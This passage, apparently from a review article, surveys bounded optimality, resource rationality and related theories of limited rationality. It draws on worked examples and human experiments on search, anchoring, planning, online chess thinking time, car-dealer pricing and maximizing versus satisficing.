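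The aspiration level can make the universal program stop too soon. Suppose each second lowers the score by 0.12 and doing nothing is not allowed. The best program on the original machine is then Quick, so the aspiration level is 0.2. On the faster machine, the universal program stops after half a second and scores 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.14. As the theorem guarantees, this is better than Quick's score of −0.04 on the original machine. But the faster machine could have run Slow in 1.75 seconds and scored 0.49. The theorem allows this shortfall because it compares the universal program only with programs on the slower machine.

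The program is universal across time pressures but not across goals. Deadlines and time costs are part of the utility function in this framework, so the program tolerates some changes to that function, but only those that leave the ranking of actions the same. A post office that starts to receive letters twice as fast can keep its universal program. If it decides to sort parcels by weight instead of address, the designer has to start again, because a network that was good at choosing bins may now choose the wrong ones.

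### Can anyone find the best program?

A bounded-optimal program exists for any finite machine, but we may be unable to identify it. Russell (2017) argues in *Defining Intelligence* that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs, so one of them must be best, or several must tie for best. A computer with eight megabytes of memory has 2 to the power of 2²⁶ possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a small share of these programs play legal chess, but even those are far too many to test.

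Even comparing two chess programs can take many games. Suppose one program wins 51% of its games and another wins 50%, against the same group of opponents and with no draws. Each would have to play about 20,000 games before the difference clearly stood out from chance.

Some searches for better programs provably cannot succeed in general, but the proofs do not apply directly to a finite machine with timed tests. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that its negative results depend on programs that may run forever. If the searcher considers a fixed number of proposals and limits the time for generating and testing each one, the search always finishes and never accepts a program that scores no higher than the current one. The guarantee covers only improvements among those proposals, which may not include the best program.

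The objection therefore leaves the definition intact but limits its use as an instruction to designers. Perfect rationality can require actions that no program on the machine could produce in time. The machine can always run a bounded optimal program, but there may be no designer able to find it, and a designer who searches for it has to decide when to stop. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that the strict standard will probably be hard to meet for agents more complicated than theirs. They expect the details of the best designs to be obscure, and think learning will play a large part in finding them. A designer can still use the standard to compare the programs she has, since the better program is the one with the higher expected score.

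### Dependence on the machine and the environment

Another objection is that whether a program is boundedly optimal depends on the machine it runs on. With a deadline of six seconds, Middle is the best program on the original machine, but on a machine 20% faster, Slow finishes in 5.8 seconds and becomes the best. A program can therefore stop being rational because someone installs a better chip, even though it handles every letter as well as before. Russell and Subramanian accept this and call their standard machine-dependent. They speculate that good designs will be fairly stable across machines that are neither so small that every detail matters nor so powerful that perfect rationality is within reach.

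Bounded optimality is defined relative to a machine, which suits an engineer who wants the best program for a particular computer. It is less suited to measuring how intelligent a system is, because a program that makes perfect use of a pocket calculator counts as bounded-optimal, while a much more capable program with a small inefficiency does not. The two agents' scores can still be compared to see which achieves more.

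Dependence on the assumed environments is harder to defend, because the assumptions can be wrong. Suppose a designer believes that the deadline is always at eight seconds and therefore installs Slow, the bounded-optimal program for that environment. If the deadline is really random between 0 and 10 seconds, her agent scores 0.21 when it could have scored 0.25. If the deadline is always at six seconds, the agent scores 0 when it could have scored 0.5.

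Bounded optimality needs probabilities, as does every standard based on expected utility. In classical decision theory these probabilities represent the agent's own beliefs, but in Russell and Subramanian's definition they are the designer's, and the agent may have no beliefs at all. Someone who agrees with the designer on everything about the agent can therefore still disagree about whether it is rational, if they disagree about which environments are likely.

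A narrow set of environments also makes the standard too easy to meet. If a chess computer will only face one opponent who always plays the same moves, the best program can be a stored list of winning replies. Few people would call this intelligent play. Russell and Subramanian judge an agent first by what it does and not by whether it thinks, so they would have to accept the list as optimal for that task. As the range of opponents widens, the list outgrows the machine's memory, and the program has to work out some of its replies. Limited memory therefore gives the designer grounds to build an agent that reasons, but only if its environment is varied enough.

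### Russell's later assessments

Russell and Subramanian claimed in 1995 that bounded optimality is desirable in practice, that designers can build provably bounded-optimal programs, and that artificial intelligence can be usefully described as the study of bounded optimality. They were confident about the first claim, proved the second for their simple agents, and wrote that the third might or might not stand the test of time.

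Russell kept to the third claim. He reviewed the candidate standards again in *Rationality and Intelligence* in 1997 and updated the review in 2016. He still held that bounded optimality is closer than the older ideal to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, and that it narrows the gap between theory and practice. The updated version draws on newer research into how programs can select their computations and plan at several levels of detail. In the 2017 conversation, Russell said that progress comes from first solving the problem for very restricted machines and environments, as the 1995 paper does.

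In 2017 he went further, saying that "the notion of rational action does not make sense for bounded systems". In his view, if an agent cannot calculate what it should do, the question of what it should do has no answer, and one can only ask which configuration would do best on average across the decisions it will face. But the 1995 model gives each action an expected reward, whether or not the agent can calculate it. If a mail sorter sends a letter to the wrong bin, that action was worse by the designer's own scores than choosing the right bin, even if no program for the machine would have made fewer mistakes overall. Bounded optimality is a reason not to blame the program for the mistake, but some actions are still better than others.

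Moral philosophy has a similar division between act utilitarians, who ask which action has the best results, and rule utilitarians, who ask which general policy does. Russell and Subramanian note that philosophers moved towards rules because what is rational for an individual can conflict with what is rational for society, not because the best act is hard to calculate. The philosopher Daniel Dennett came closer to Russell and Subramanian's reasoning in 1986, when he used a philosophy department's procedure for admitting doctoral students to argue that the best decision procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

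A program that is best overall can repeatedly make the same kind of mistake, because correcting it would take time or memory that the machine can use better elsewhere. Russell observed that many researchers now explain human errors this way, but added that the explanation depends on making enough assumptions about the hardware. The psychologist Falk Lieder, one of these researchers, builds on the 1995 framework to define resource rationality (Lieder, 2020).

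## Computational and resource rationality as theories of mind

Russell and Subramanian wrote for engineers, who need to find a program for a given machine. Psychologists have to work out which programs the brain already runs. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) points out that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given set of observations, so behavior alone cannot identify these programs. One way to narrow the choice is to assume that the brain's program is close to the best one its hardware could run, and then work out what that best program would be.

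### From designing programs to explaining them

Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, turned this assumption into a method. The theorist specifies a machine with limited abilities, the environments it has adapted to, and a utility function. The theorist then derives the program that scores best on that machine, simulates it on an experimental task, and compares the result with what people do. Lewis and colleagues chose the name "computational rationality" because many psychologists associated "bounded rationality" with a rejection of optimization.

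In one example from Lewis and colleagues, participants respond aloud to the pitch of a tone and by hand to a visual pattern. They earn more points for faster responses and lose points if the manual response comes first. Reaction times vary, so a participant who leaves a very short gap between the two responses will sometimes get them in the wrong order. Some psychologists think that the mind can select only one response at a time, and others think it can select several at once. Lewis and colleagues set up the problem of finding the best program for each kind of machine, with the experimenters' scoring scheme as the utility function. Each program predicts how participants will time their responses. Any difference between the predictions comes from the assumed machine, so the participants' timing is evidence about which machine they have.

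The theorist may need extensive computation to find the best program, but Lewis and colleagues do not assume that the participant does this work. The participant only has to run the program, which could have come from practice, instruction or evolution.

Others reached similar ideas at about the same time. Samuel Gershman, Eric Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum wrote a 2015 paper that *More Than Irrational* (2025) counts among the founding works of computational rationality. In *The Algorithmic Mind* (2014), Icard proposed a "boundedly rational analysis" of how people draw inferences. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) started from the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a mind solves and the steps it takes to solve it. Psychologists had mostly applied standards of rationality to the problem, and Griffiths and colleagues wanted to extend them towards the steps.

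### Accuracy and its price

Lieder and Griffiths call their version resource rationality. For a single decision, the resource-rational strategy is

h* = argmax { E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of running h] }, over every h in H_B,

where H_B is the set of strategies that a brain B can carry out and u is the person's utility function. The cost is an opportunity cost, since time and memory spent on this decision are not available for later ones. A quick strategy can therefore beat a more accurate one when time is expensive, as it did among Russell and Subramanian's three procedures.

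Lieder and Griffiths derive this formula from a more basic one, in which the best mind for a given brain is the one with the highest expected utility over a whole life. If a life divides into separate episodes, each decision can be scored on its own, with a deduction for what it takes from the other episodes. On this account, thinking counts against a decision only because the person could be doing something else she values. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) instead describes resource-rational analysis as adding cognitive costs to the agent's utility function. This description would also cover someone who simply dislikes mental effort, and it lets the theorist add to what the person is assumed to want.

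The rest of the utility function remains an input. Lieder and Griffiths write that someone who values advancing human knowledge above everything else could rationally spend thousands of hours on astrophysics, while someone who does not care about that goal could rationally hold serious misconceptions about the universe.

### Anchoring in five steps

People's estimates of a quantity tend to stay close to whatever number they had in mind beforehand, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it became a standard example of irrationality after Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. Lieder and his co-authors analyzed it in the five steps of their method:

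1. Describe the problem and its ideal solution. Here the person has to estimate a quantity, and the ideal is the best estimate given what she knows.
2. Propose a class of strategies the mind might use, with their costs and the value of accuracy. In the model, she starts at the anchor and makes a series of random adjustments, keeping or rejecting each one so that enough of them would lead to the ideal answer. Each adjustment takes time.
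3. Find the strategy in that class with the best trade-off. The only thing to choose is the number of adjustments, so the best strategy minimizes the cost of error plus the cost of time.
4. Compare its predictions with data.
5. Revise the assumptions and repeat, or stop if they are already realistic enough.

A simplified version without the randomness shows why bias remains. Suppose someone is guessing the number of beans in a jar, and her knowledge supports an estimate of 500. Each adjustment halves her distance from that estimate. She loses one point for every bean of error and 30 points for every adjustment. If she starts from 900, three adjustments take her to 550. A fourth would save her 25 points but lose her 30, so she should stop at 550.

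| Situation | Best number of adjustments | Guess from an anchor of 900 | Guess from an anchor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 3 | 550 | 450 |
| An adjustment costs 60 points | 2 | 600 | 400 |
| A bean of error costs 2 points | 4 | 525 | 475 |

The anchor affects her guess in every row, although she makes the best number of adjustments each time. The bias grows when the penalty for time is higher and shrinks when the penalty for errors is higher. Lieder's full model makes the same two predictions, and he reports that two experiments confirmed them. These predictions are better evidence than the bias itself, which many other theories could explain. But they more directly support the claim that people respond to incentives than the claim that people stop adjusting at the best point, because someone who always made one adjustment too few would show the same pattern.

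### Paying to depart from a default

In the anchoring model, the theorist has to guess which mental steps people take and how many resources each one uses. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun avoided this guesswork by using information theory to measure the resources a decision requires. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), they argue that any decision maker is a physical system, so processing information always uses physical resources. They developed the approach in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012; journal version 2013).

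The agent starts with default behavior, which assigns a probability p₀(a) to each action a. It can change these to new probabilities p(a), but pays a penalty for the change. As *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) explains, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The agent maximizes

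Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/p₀(a)],

where U(a) is the utility of action a and β is the weight on utility. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another brings no gain. This requires U(a) − (1/β) ln[p(a)/p₀(a)] to be equal for all actions, so

p(a) = p₀(a)e^(βU(a)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and by default the agent picks each half the time. It should then pick the better one with probability e^β/(e^β + 1), which is 0.73 when β is 1 and 0.95 when β is 3. The table compares these probabilities with other choices, after subtracting the penalty.

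| Probability of the better action | Net score when β = 1 | Net score when β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (the default) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 | **0.62** | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | **0.79** |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

At either weight, an agent that always picked the better action would incur too large a penalty for departing from its default to do best. As β grows, the penalty shrinks towards zero and the agent becomes an ordinary maximizer of expected utility. The best policy also depends on the default. If habit leads the agent to pick the worse action nine times in ten, it should pick the better one with probability only 0.23 when β is 1, and 0.69 when β is 3.

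The economist Christopher Sims had used a closely related measure in his 2003 theory of rational inattention, in which people divide a limited capacity for attention as well as possible. In his theory the default is the agent's average behavior, and making actions depend on the facts uses up attention. Lieder and Griffiths give the example of consumers who do not become more frugal as their bank balance drops, although they could check it for free. The theory also accounts for reactions to financial news that come late and then all at once.

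The information-theoretic penalty is easy to calculate because it leaves out how the agent reaches its decision. Suppose one person has to say whether a 500-digit number is even, and another whether it is prime. If both start with 50-50 odds and finish certain, the penalty is the same for both, although the first only has to look at the last digit and the second has to do a long calculation. The measure therefore suits limits on perception and memory better than the limits on computation that make exact planning hard.

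### When ignoring information improves accuracy

In all these models, a person who uses a simple strategy accepts a worse answer to save time or effort. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that simple strategies can give better answers, even when thinking takes no time or effort. They call their approach ecological rationality because they judge a strategy by how well it fits the environment. With take-the-best, one of their best-known rules, a person compares two options on the most reliable cue and looks at the next cue only if the first does not distinguish between them.

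Simple rules can be more accurate than complex ones because an agent that uses more information also has to estimate more quantities, and may estimate them badly. Suppose a garden adds $4,000 to the price of a house in some town, while other differences between houses give prices a standard deviation of $20,000. A valuer compares the average price of ten houses with gardens and ten without. Her estimate of a garden's value will typically be wrong by about $8,900. If she ignored gardens, she would be wrong by only $4,000. She would need 50 houses of each kind before her estimate was as good as ignoring gardens, and 200 of each to reduce the error to $2,000. The arithmetic takes her almost no effort, so saved effort cannot explain why the simple rule is more accurate.

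A defender of optimization can reply that the valuer used the wrong method. If she knew that features like gardens usually change a price by about $4,000 in either direction, she should divide her estimate from the ten pairs by six. Her typical error would then be about $3,650, or $350 less than if she ignored gardens. But if she wrongly believed such features usually change a price by $40,000, the same method would hardly reduce her estimate, and her typical error would be about $8,500, or $4,500 more than if she ignored gardens. Gigerenzer's case is therefore strongest where people have little reliable knowledge of how their environment works.

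Lieder and Griffiths accept that simple rules can beat complex ones and regard resource rationality as a version of ecological rationality. They also give a second formula for people who do not know their true environment. It scores a strategy by its average performance across all the environments consistent with a person's experience.

In one case the two programs arrived at almost the same rule. Lieder wrote an algorithm that searches for resource-rational strategies and applied it to choices between bets with hidden payoffs. Inspecting a payoff cost the equivalent of one cent, no payoff exceeded 25 cents, and one outcome was much more likely than the others. The algorithm found a new rule that checks what each bet pays in the most likely outcome and takes the first that pays at least about 16 cents. The rule combines take-the-best with Simon's satisficing.

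*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) is a more recent attempt to connect them, deriving take-the-best from uncertainty about how reliable the cues are. When that uncertainty is low, the agent should combine all the cues, but when it is high, each cue past a certain point makes matters worse by the paper's measure, so the agent should stop there. The paper presents this as complementary to resource rationality, since a person may ignore a cue because it takes too much effort to use, because it is unreliable, or both. The dispute continues, however, because the paper justifies take-the-best as the solution to an optimization problem, and *Embodied Heuristics* had already objected to economists treating bounded rationality that way.

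### Who solves the optimization problem?

Resource rationality was meant to replace calculations that nobody could carry out. But finding the best strategy for a brain is also a calculation, and the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues object that it may be intractable too. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) separates why people cannot be fully rational from how a limited agent should best depart from full rationality. The objection is that answering the second question may be as infeasible as being fully rational.

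Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never have to solve the problem, because evolution, childhood development and learning have usually solved it for them. This explains how a person can use a good strategy without calculating anything, and it stops the regress of deciding how long to decide. But evolution and learning are also physical processes with limited time, so they cannot make the search feasible if no shortcut exists. Twenty cues, for example, can be put in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, and ten billion people each trying a new order every day would need more than 600,000 years to try them all.

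Lieder and Griffiths write that the mechanisms of adaptation are limited, so people's strategies should be only approximately resource-rational. The same limits apply to choosing how to decide, so on their account a resource-rational person will sometimes act on impulse and sometimes overthink. Evolution need not find the best order if many others are nearly as good and small changes lead towards them.

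This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the method, which was appealing because optimization would pick out one mechanism from infinitely many. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that if a wide range of strategies do almost equally well, adaptation need not produce the best one. A good strategy is then easier to find, but it is harder to predict which one people will use.

The theorist has the same difficulty. Lewis and colleagues leave it to the theorist to find the best program, which even with computers is possible only if the problem is small enough. In 2020 Lieder and Griffiths wrote that researchers had applied the automatic methods only to laboratory tasks with a simple and fully known structure.

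### Can the theory fit anything?

Older rational models let a theorist fit people's behavior by adjusting up to three things: their prior beliefs, the data they have seen and their utilities. Lieder and Griffiths say that resource-rational analysis adds two more, the mental resources people have and the penalty for using them. In a commentary on their article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs warned that this invites "just-so" stories. They noted that theorists had assumed limits on time in studies of decisions, on storage in studies of memory, and on the number of variables in studies of reasoning.

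The two-action example shows how this can go wrong. If someone picks the better action 73% of the time, a weight of 1 fits her perfectly. But we could fit any figure between 50% and 100% by choosing a different weight, and any lower figure by choosing an unequal default, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the theory. Now suppose we raise the value of the better action from 1 to 3. With the same weight and default, she should pick it 95% of the time. If she picks it only 80% of the time, we could say that her weight has changed, but the theory is testable only if we are willing to conclude instead that the model is wrong.

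Some of its supporters openly protect the central assumption of optimality. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) write that when a prediction fails, the theorist should revise the assumed limits, so that optimality is "maintained (but not tested)". This is acceptable if the aim is to discover the limits, and physicists also hold some assumptions fixed while they test others. But then a successful model cannot show that people are rational. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, complained that researchers sometimes turned a method for generating hypotheses into a claim about what people are like.

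Lieder and Griffiths agreed that their method could not prove people resource-rational, but said that this had never been its goal. The complaint still has some merit, because Lieder claims in his dissertation summary to refute the view that anchoring shows people to be fundamentally irrational. He and Griffiths also argue that individual mistakes do not refute resource rationality, since a strategy that is best on average will sometimes fail. When Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus pointed to ordinary failures of memory, Lieder and Griffiths suggested that human memory might suit the environments in which it evolved, where nobody had to remember a ten-digit number. That may be true, but it means the theorist can also adjust the assumed environment to fit the behavior.

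Several rules reduce this freedom. Lewis and colleagues require the theorist to derive the best program without looking at the data it has to explain. They also recommend assuming a mental limit only after showing that an agent without it would behave differently from people. Bates and colleagues would allow only limits on how much information a mental channel can carry. Lieder and Griffiths reject this because some limits concern how much computation a person can do with the information. The penalty in Ortega and Braun's model also leaves out this computation. Lieder and Griffiths prefer to measure limits such as processing speed separately. Where that is impossible, they would judge a model by its predictions about behavior it was not built to fit.

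With these rules, evidence can count against the theory. Lieder and Griffiths report that people making simple perceptual judgments gather more information than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy allows. In the task with hidden payoffs, Lieder estimated that people were at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been. Both results depend on the assumed costs, which Lieder and Griffiths admit are difficult to measure.

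*More Than Irrational* shows that researchers still often work in the other direction. It describes a large body of work that infers an agent's hidden limits from its suboptimal behavior, and adds a model of limited memory. Such inference can help a software designer predict what a forgetful user will do next. But it assumes that the user makes good use of a poor memory, so the inferred limits cannot be evidence that she does.

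## Experiments and field studies of human choice

A person who picks an inferior option may prefer it, or she may have stopped looking before she found a better one. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, point out that a choice need not reveal a preference if the person did not know about the alternatives. Final choices alone also cannot test Simon's threshold rule. If we do not know the order in which someone looked at the options, we can explain any choice by supposing that all the options were good enough and she took the first one she saw. Researchers therefore need to observe the search as well as its result.

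### Watching people search

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) asked students at New York University to choose between amounts of money, each written in words as a string of additions and subtractions, such as "six plus nine minus eleven plus two". Students could win the value of the option they chose. A screen showed 10, 20 or 40 options, with either three or seven operations in each. The options differed only in how much they were worth and how hard they were to work out, so there was little doubt that a student should want the one worth the most.

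Without a time limit, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the best option 38% of the time and gave up $3.12 a round on average. On the hardest screens, with 40 long sums, they missed it 65% of the time and gave up $7.12.

Another 76 students did a version that showed how their search progressed. They could change their selection at any time during two minutes, but only their selection at one random moment counted, and they did not learn which moment until the round was over, so it was in their interest to keep the best option they had found so far selected. Most students seemed to work through the sums one at a time and switch when they found a larger amount. For 68 of the 76, switches led to larger amounts more consistently than in 95% of simulations of random switching.

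Caplin and colleagues then estimated a stopping threshold for each kind of screen. The rule of continuing below the threshold and stopping above it matched about 86% of decisions for short sums and 78% for long ones, while stopping at random would match 50%. These figures slightly overstate the rule's accuracy, because the thresholds were estimated from the same decisions.

Two rival explanations fit the results less well. Students who found a large amount right away stopped early, which they would not have done if they had been searching for a fixed time. Arithmetic mistakes alone also accounted for too few of the misses. Simulated students who examined every option but made such mistakes missed the best one in 44% of rounds on the hardest screens, compared with 81% for the real students in this version.

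The students stopped at a threshold, but an optimal searcher would too, as the house seller did when she had to pay for each day she waited. The amounts on the screen averaged about $4, and large ones were rare. A student holding $10.05 had about an 8% chance that the next sum would beat it, by about $4 on average when it did, so she could expect to gain about 32 cents by working it out. If $10.05 was her optimal threshold, avoiding that effort must have been worth 32 cents to her. The table applies this calculation to the thresholds that Caplin and colleagues estimated for students without a time limit.

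| Options on the screen | Threshold, short sums | Implied cost per sum | Threshold, long sums | Implied cost per sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10.05 | 32 cents | $8.41 | 48 cents |
| 20 | $11.73 | 21 cents | $8.39 | 49 cents |
| 40 | $16.38 | 6 cents | $10.39 | 29 cents |

Students settled for less when the sums were longer, as an optimal searcher would. But they also held out for more when the screen showed 40 options, which is not optimal. Their thresholds for short sums would fit optimal search only if the cost of checking each sum fell from 32 cents to 6 cents as the number of options grew, yet a short sum takes the same effort however many others surround it. Caplin and colleagues suggest that students may have followed a habit from everyday life, where looking around a larger selection helps people learn what is available.

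In the version with the random moment, further search late in a round was unlikely to affect the payment, so an optimal searcher would have lowered her threshold as time passed. Caplin and colleagues found little sign of this. A model with a falling threshold conflicted with 32% of the comparisons it allowed between options, compared with 24% for a model with a fixed threshold. They conclude that students may have used satisficing as a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings, which was Simon's original proposal.

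Outside the laboratory, thresholds seem to fall. Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2011), in *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, note that standard models of job search imply a constant minimum acceptable wage, but that the evidence strongly suggests people lower it the longer they look. This need not conflict with the students' behavior, because Caplin and colleagues showed them a graph of how likely each amount was, so a run of low amounts gave them no reason to expect less from the next one. A job seeker who gets no good offers does have reason to expect less, and her savings may also be running out. She might be adjusting her aspirations as Simon described, or optimizing with more pessimistic expectations.

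Where people look also affects what they choose. About half of the 76 students searched the screen from top to bottom, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eye movements as they chose under time pressure and found a similar bias towards certain regions of the display. People were good at picking the best of the items they had seen, and their rule for stopping combined features of satisficing and optimal search.

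### Planning one click at a time

Planning is harder to observe than a search through separate options, because each discovery changes which steps are worth considering next. Psychologists made it observable with a game in which a participant guides a spider through a web in three moves. Every spot on the web hides a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Before moving, the participant can click on a spot to see what it holds, but each click takes three seconds. The researchers worked out the optimal policy for where to click next and when to stop, given a penalty for each click.

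Participants came fairly close to the optimal policy. In the first of four experiments, they earned 0.92 points a round less than they could have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than they would have earned by clicking at random. The optimal policy best predicted the behavior of 45 people. A simple strategy of exploring whichever route looked best so far, which was nearly optimal in this game, was a better fit for another 41, and neither fitted the remaining nine.

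The optimal policy in this game depends somewhat on how good the best route is, but more on how far that route is ahead of the next best, so it is not a simple threshold rule. Participants also paid attention to this lead, though less than they should have. The lead matters in the web because a half-explored route may be nearly as good as the best one. The students choosing between sums could ignore it, because every sum they had not worked out was equally promising and only the best amount so far mattered. Whether a fixed threshold is a good stopping rule therefore depends on the task, and people seem to be partly aware of this.

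In a later experiment, the large gains and losses were near the start of each route for some participants, near the end for others, and anywhere along it for the rest. The order in which people explored differed between these cases, as it did under the optimal policy. Participants who were free to click anywhere usually looked at the end first when the largest amounts were there.

When the amounts were equally spread out, participants also explored forwards from the start more often than the optimal policy did, in 92% of their clicks compared with 76%. Similarly, when they planned a road trip and had to look up the price of a hotel in each city, they looked up cities out of order only 7% of the time, although they did so more often when it was more useful. Working forwards did them little harm in the web, and may reflect a limit on memory or imagination that the model left out.

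The experiments are better evidence about the order in which people plan than about how much they plan. The researchers used the clicks to estimate how much participants disliked clicking, so someone who clicked very little could count as optimal because the model inferred a strong dislike of clicking. The game may also change how people plan, since they click to reveal a result instead of imagining it.

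Practice brings people closer to the best strategy. Lieder reports three experiments in which people learned to think more if they had been thinking too little, to think less if they had been thinking too much, and which strategy suited the task. In another experiment, on bets with hidden payoffs, people frequently used the satisficing rule his algorithm had found when that rule was the best use of their effort.

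### Putting a price on time

In these games, a researcher has to infer how much people mind the effort. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, set a price on time instead, to find out whether people stay close to their first guess because moving further from it takes too long.

They recruited 30 people online and excluded six who had misunderstood the task. The remaining 24 saw ten examples of when a bus had left and then predicted its departure on other days. Everyone made 20 predictions under each of four schemes. Depending on the scheme, a participant lost 30 points for each second she took, 10 points for each unit of error, both or neither. Lieder and colleagues estimated how far people moved from their starting guess towards the actual departure time:

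| | Errors lose no points | Errors lose points |
|---|---|---|
| Time loses no points | 44% of the way | 58% |
| Time loses points | 20% | 43% |

As the model predicted, people moved further from their starting guess when errors were penalized heavily and less far when slow answers were. Lieder and colleagues found the same two effects in a second experiment, in which they supplied the starting guess.

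The percentages are harder to interpret than the differences between them. Lieder and colleagues inferred the starting guesses in the first experiment from the pattern of errors rather than observing them. Also, because each bus's departure time depended partly on chance, even a perfect forecaster would have predicted too late a time for unusually early buses and too early a time for unusually late ones. These errors look like those of an adjustment that stopped too soon. But chance cannot explain why the points made a difference, since the buses were equally unpredictable under all four schemes.

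The points did not capture everything the participants wanted. When they lost points for taking time but not for errors, someone who cared only about points would have answered immediately. Participants still moved a fifth of the way towards the right answer. They may have wanted to be accurate for its own sake, or they may have been slow to adapt to the scoring. They also had little reason to care about the points, since 100 points were worth one cent.

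Researchers disagree about whether people adjust at all. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, report no evidence that people move in one direction away from an anchor. This counts more against the traditional account, in which people start at the anchor and work steadily towards a plausible value, than against Lieder's model, in which adjustments are random and can go either way. But if people do not reach their estimates by adjusting, Lieder's model cannot explain their bias as the result of making the best number of adjustments, even if the bias responds to incentives as the model predicts.

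### Twelve million games of chess

Chess players have a stronger reason to use their time well, since a player whose clock runs out loses the game. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 519 million moves from 12.5 million games played on the website Lichess in 2019 under 11 different time limits.

Russek and colleagues used the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much a player could gain by thinking. They compared the best move it found when searching one step ahead with the best move it found when searching about 15 steps ahead. If the first move gives a 50% chance of winning and the second gives 70%, the benefit of thinking is 0.2. If both searches lead to the same move, the benefit is zero.

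Players took longer over positions where thinking was more useful, under every time limit. As the benefit of thinking rose from 0 to 0.4, the average time per move rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. The relationship was stronger among better players, though Russek and colleagues describe the difference as modest. Within a single game, the correlation between a player's thinking time and the benefit was typically between 0.1 and 0.2, so most of the variation in thinking time had other causes.

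A player cannot know how useful thinking will be until she has done it. Russek and colleagues therefore made a second estimate of its usefulness, based on how uncertain the quick evaluation of each move is. This estimate matched thinking times better than the first. Players spent longer on uncertain positions even when the careful search led to the same move as the quick evaluation. This can be sensible, because a player doesn't know in advance whether further thought will change her choice. But the second estimate still uses the careful search to measure uncertainty, so it contains information the player did not have.

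Russek and colleagues also measured how much a player's chance of winning fell as her clock ran down. They used this to calculate how long it was worth thinking, given the benefit of thinking. The calculated times followed the same general pattern as the players' actual times, rising with the benefit, but more slowly when it was already large, and being longer in games with more time.

The details matched less well. According to the calculation, players should move faster as their time runs down, and the game's time limit should make no difference once the time left is known. Players were actually slowest when they had an intermediate amount of time left, and the time limit did make a difference. Perhaps they learn a typical pace for each kind of game instead of working out what each second is worth. The calculation also needed an arbitrary figure for how long human thinking takes compared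 with Stockfish's, so it does not show whether players generally think for too long or not long enough.

Players might slow down in difficult positions without judging whether more thought is worthwhile. In many tasks, people take longer when they have more options or the options are harder to tell apart, and the increase levels off much as it does in chess. Russek and colleagues reply that this would not explain why players think for longer in games with more time. Their reply answers the simplest version of this explanation, but a player who slows down in difficult positions and keeps to a usual pace for each time limit would also think for longer in games with more time.

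### Car dealers and their prices

In both the laboratory studies and the chess data, people generally adjust in the right direction, thinking longer when it helps and settling for less when search is harder. They also keep habits that are not part of the best policy. In business, people often have to choose without knowing the odds, and simple rules seem to be common.

Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer studied the pricing decisions of 628 used-car dealers in 2016 and found that 97% of them used some form of aspiration level. A typical dealer sets a price, keeps it for a few weeks, and lowers it if the car has not sold. This is close to what Simon expected of a house seller who does not know the market. The dealers are experienced and depend on these decisions for their income, so boredom or low stakes are unlikely to explain their use of the rule.

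A falling price does not by itself show that a car dealer is satisficing. Cars lose value as they age, and an optimizer would also lower the price of an unsold car after learning that demand was weaker than she thought. Keeping the price fixed for long periods looks more like a rule of thumb, since the dealer learns a little more about demand each day the car goes unsold. Yet an optimizer would also change the price only occasionally if each change took time or made customers suspicious. To tell the explanations apart, we would need to know what the dealers believed about demand and how much time or customer trust they lost by changing a price.

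### Maximizers and satisficers

Researchers have also asked people how they choose. In 2002 Barry Schwartz and his colleagues published a questionnaire that separates "maximizers", who look for the best, from "satisficers", who accept what is good enough. Its 13 statements describe habits and attitudes such as checking other radio stations even when the current one is fairly satisfying, having high standards, and finding it hard to choose a gift. In seven samples totaling more than 1,700 people, those who scored as maximizers tended to be less happy, less satisfied with their lives, and more prone to regret and depression.

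Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Schwartz then followed graduating students from 11 universities as they looked for work. In the autumn, 548 students filled in a version of the questionnaire. By the following summer, the maximizers had found jobs with starting salaries about 20% higher than the satisficers' (roughly $44,500 compared with $37,100). But the maximizers were less satisfied with their jobs and felt worse during the search.

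Whether the maximizers did better depends on their goals. Their search succeeded if they wanted a high salary, even though they were disappointed, but it may have been a mistake if they wanted to be content with their jobs. Iyengar and colleagues could not assign students to be maximizers or satisficers, so other differences, such as ambition or anxiety, may partly explain both the higher salaries and the disappointment. The study therefore does not show that a maximizer would feel better if she started to satisfice, or that a satisficer would earn 20% more if she searched harder.

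Later researchers questioned what the questionnaire measures. In 2008 Gergana Nenkov and her colleagues found that it combined three separate traits: high standards, a tendency to search through many alternatives, and difficulty deciding. Someone can want the best, for example, without finding decisions painful. In the same year Dalia Diab, Michael Gillespie and Scott Highhouse wrote a new questionnaire that concentrated on wanting the best, and found that scores on it had no clear relation to life satisfaction. They concluded that the statements in the original questionnaire may have produced the apparent link between maximizing and unhappiness.

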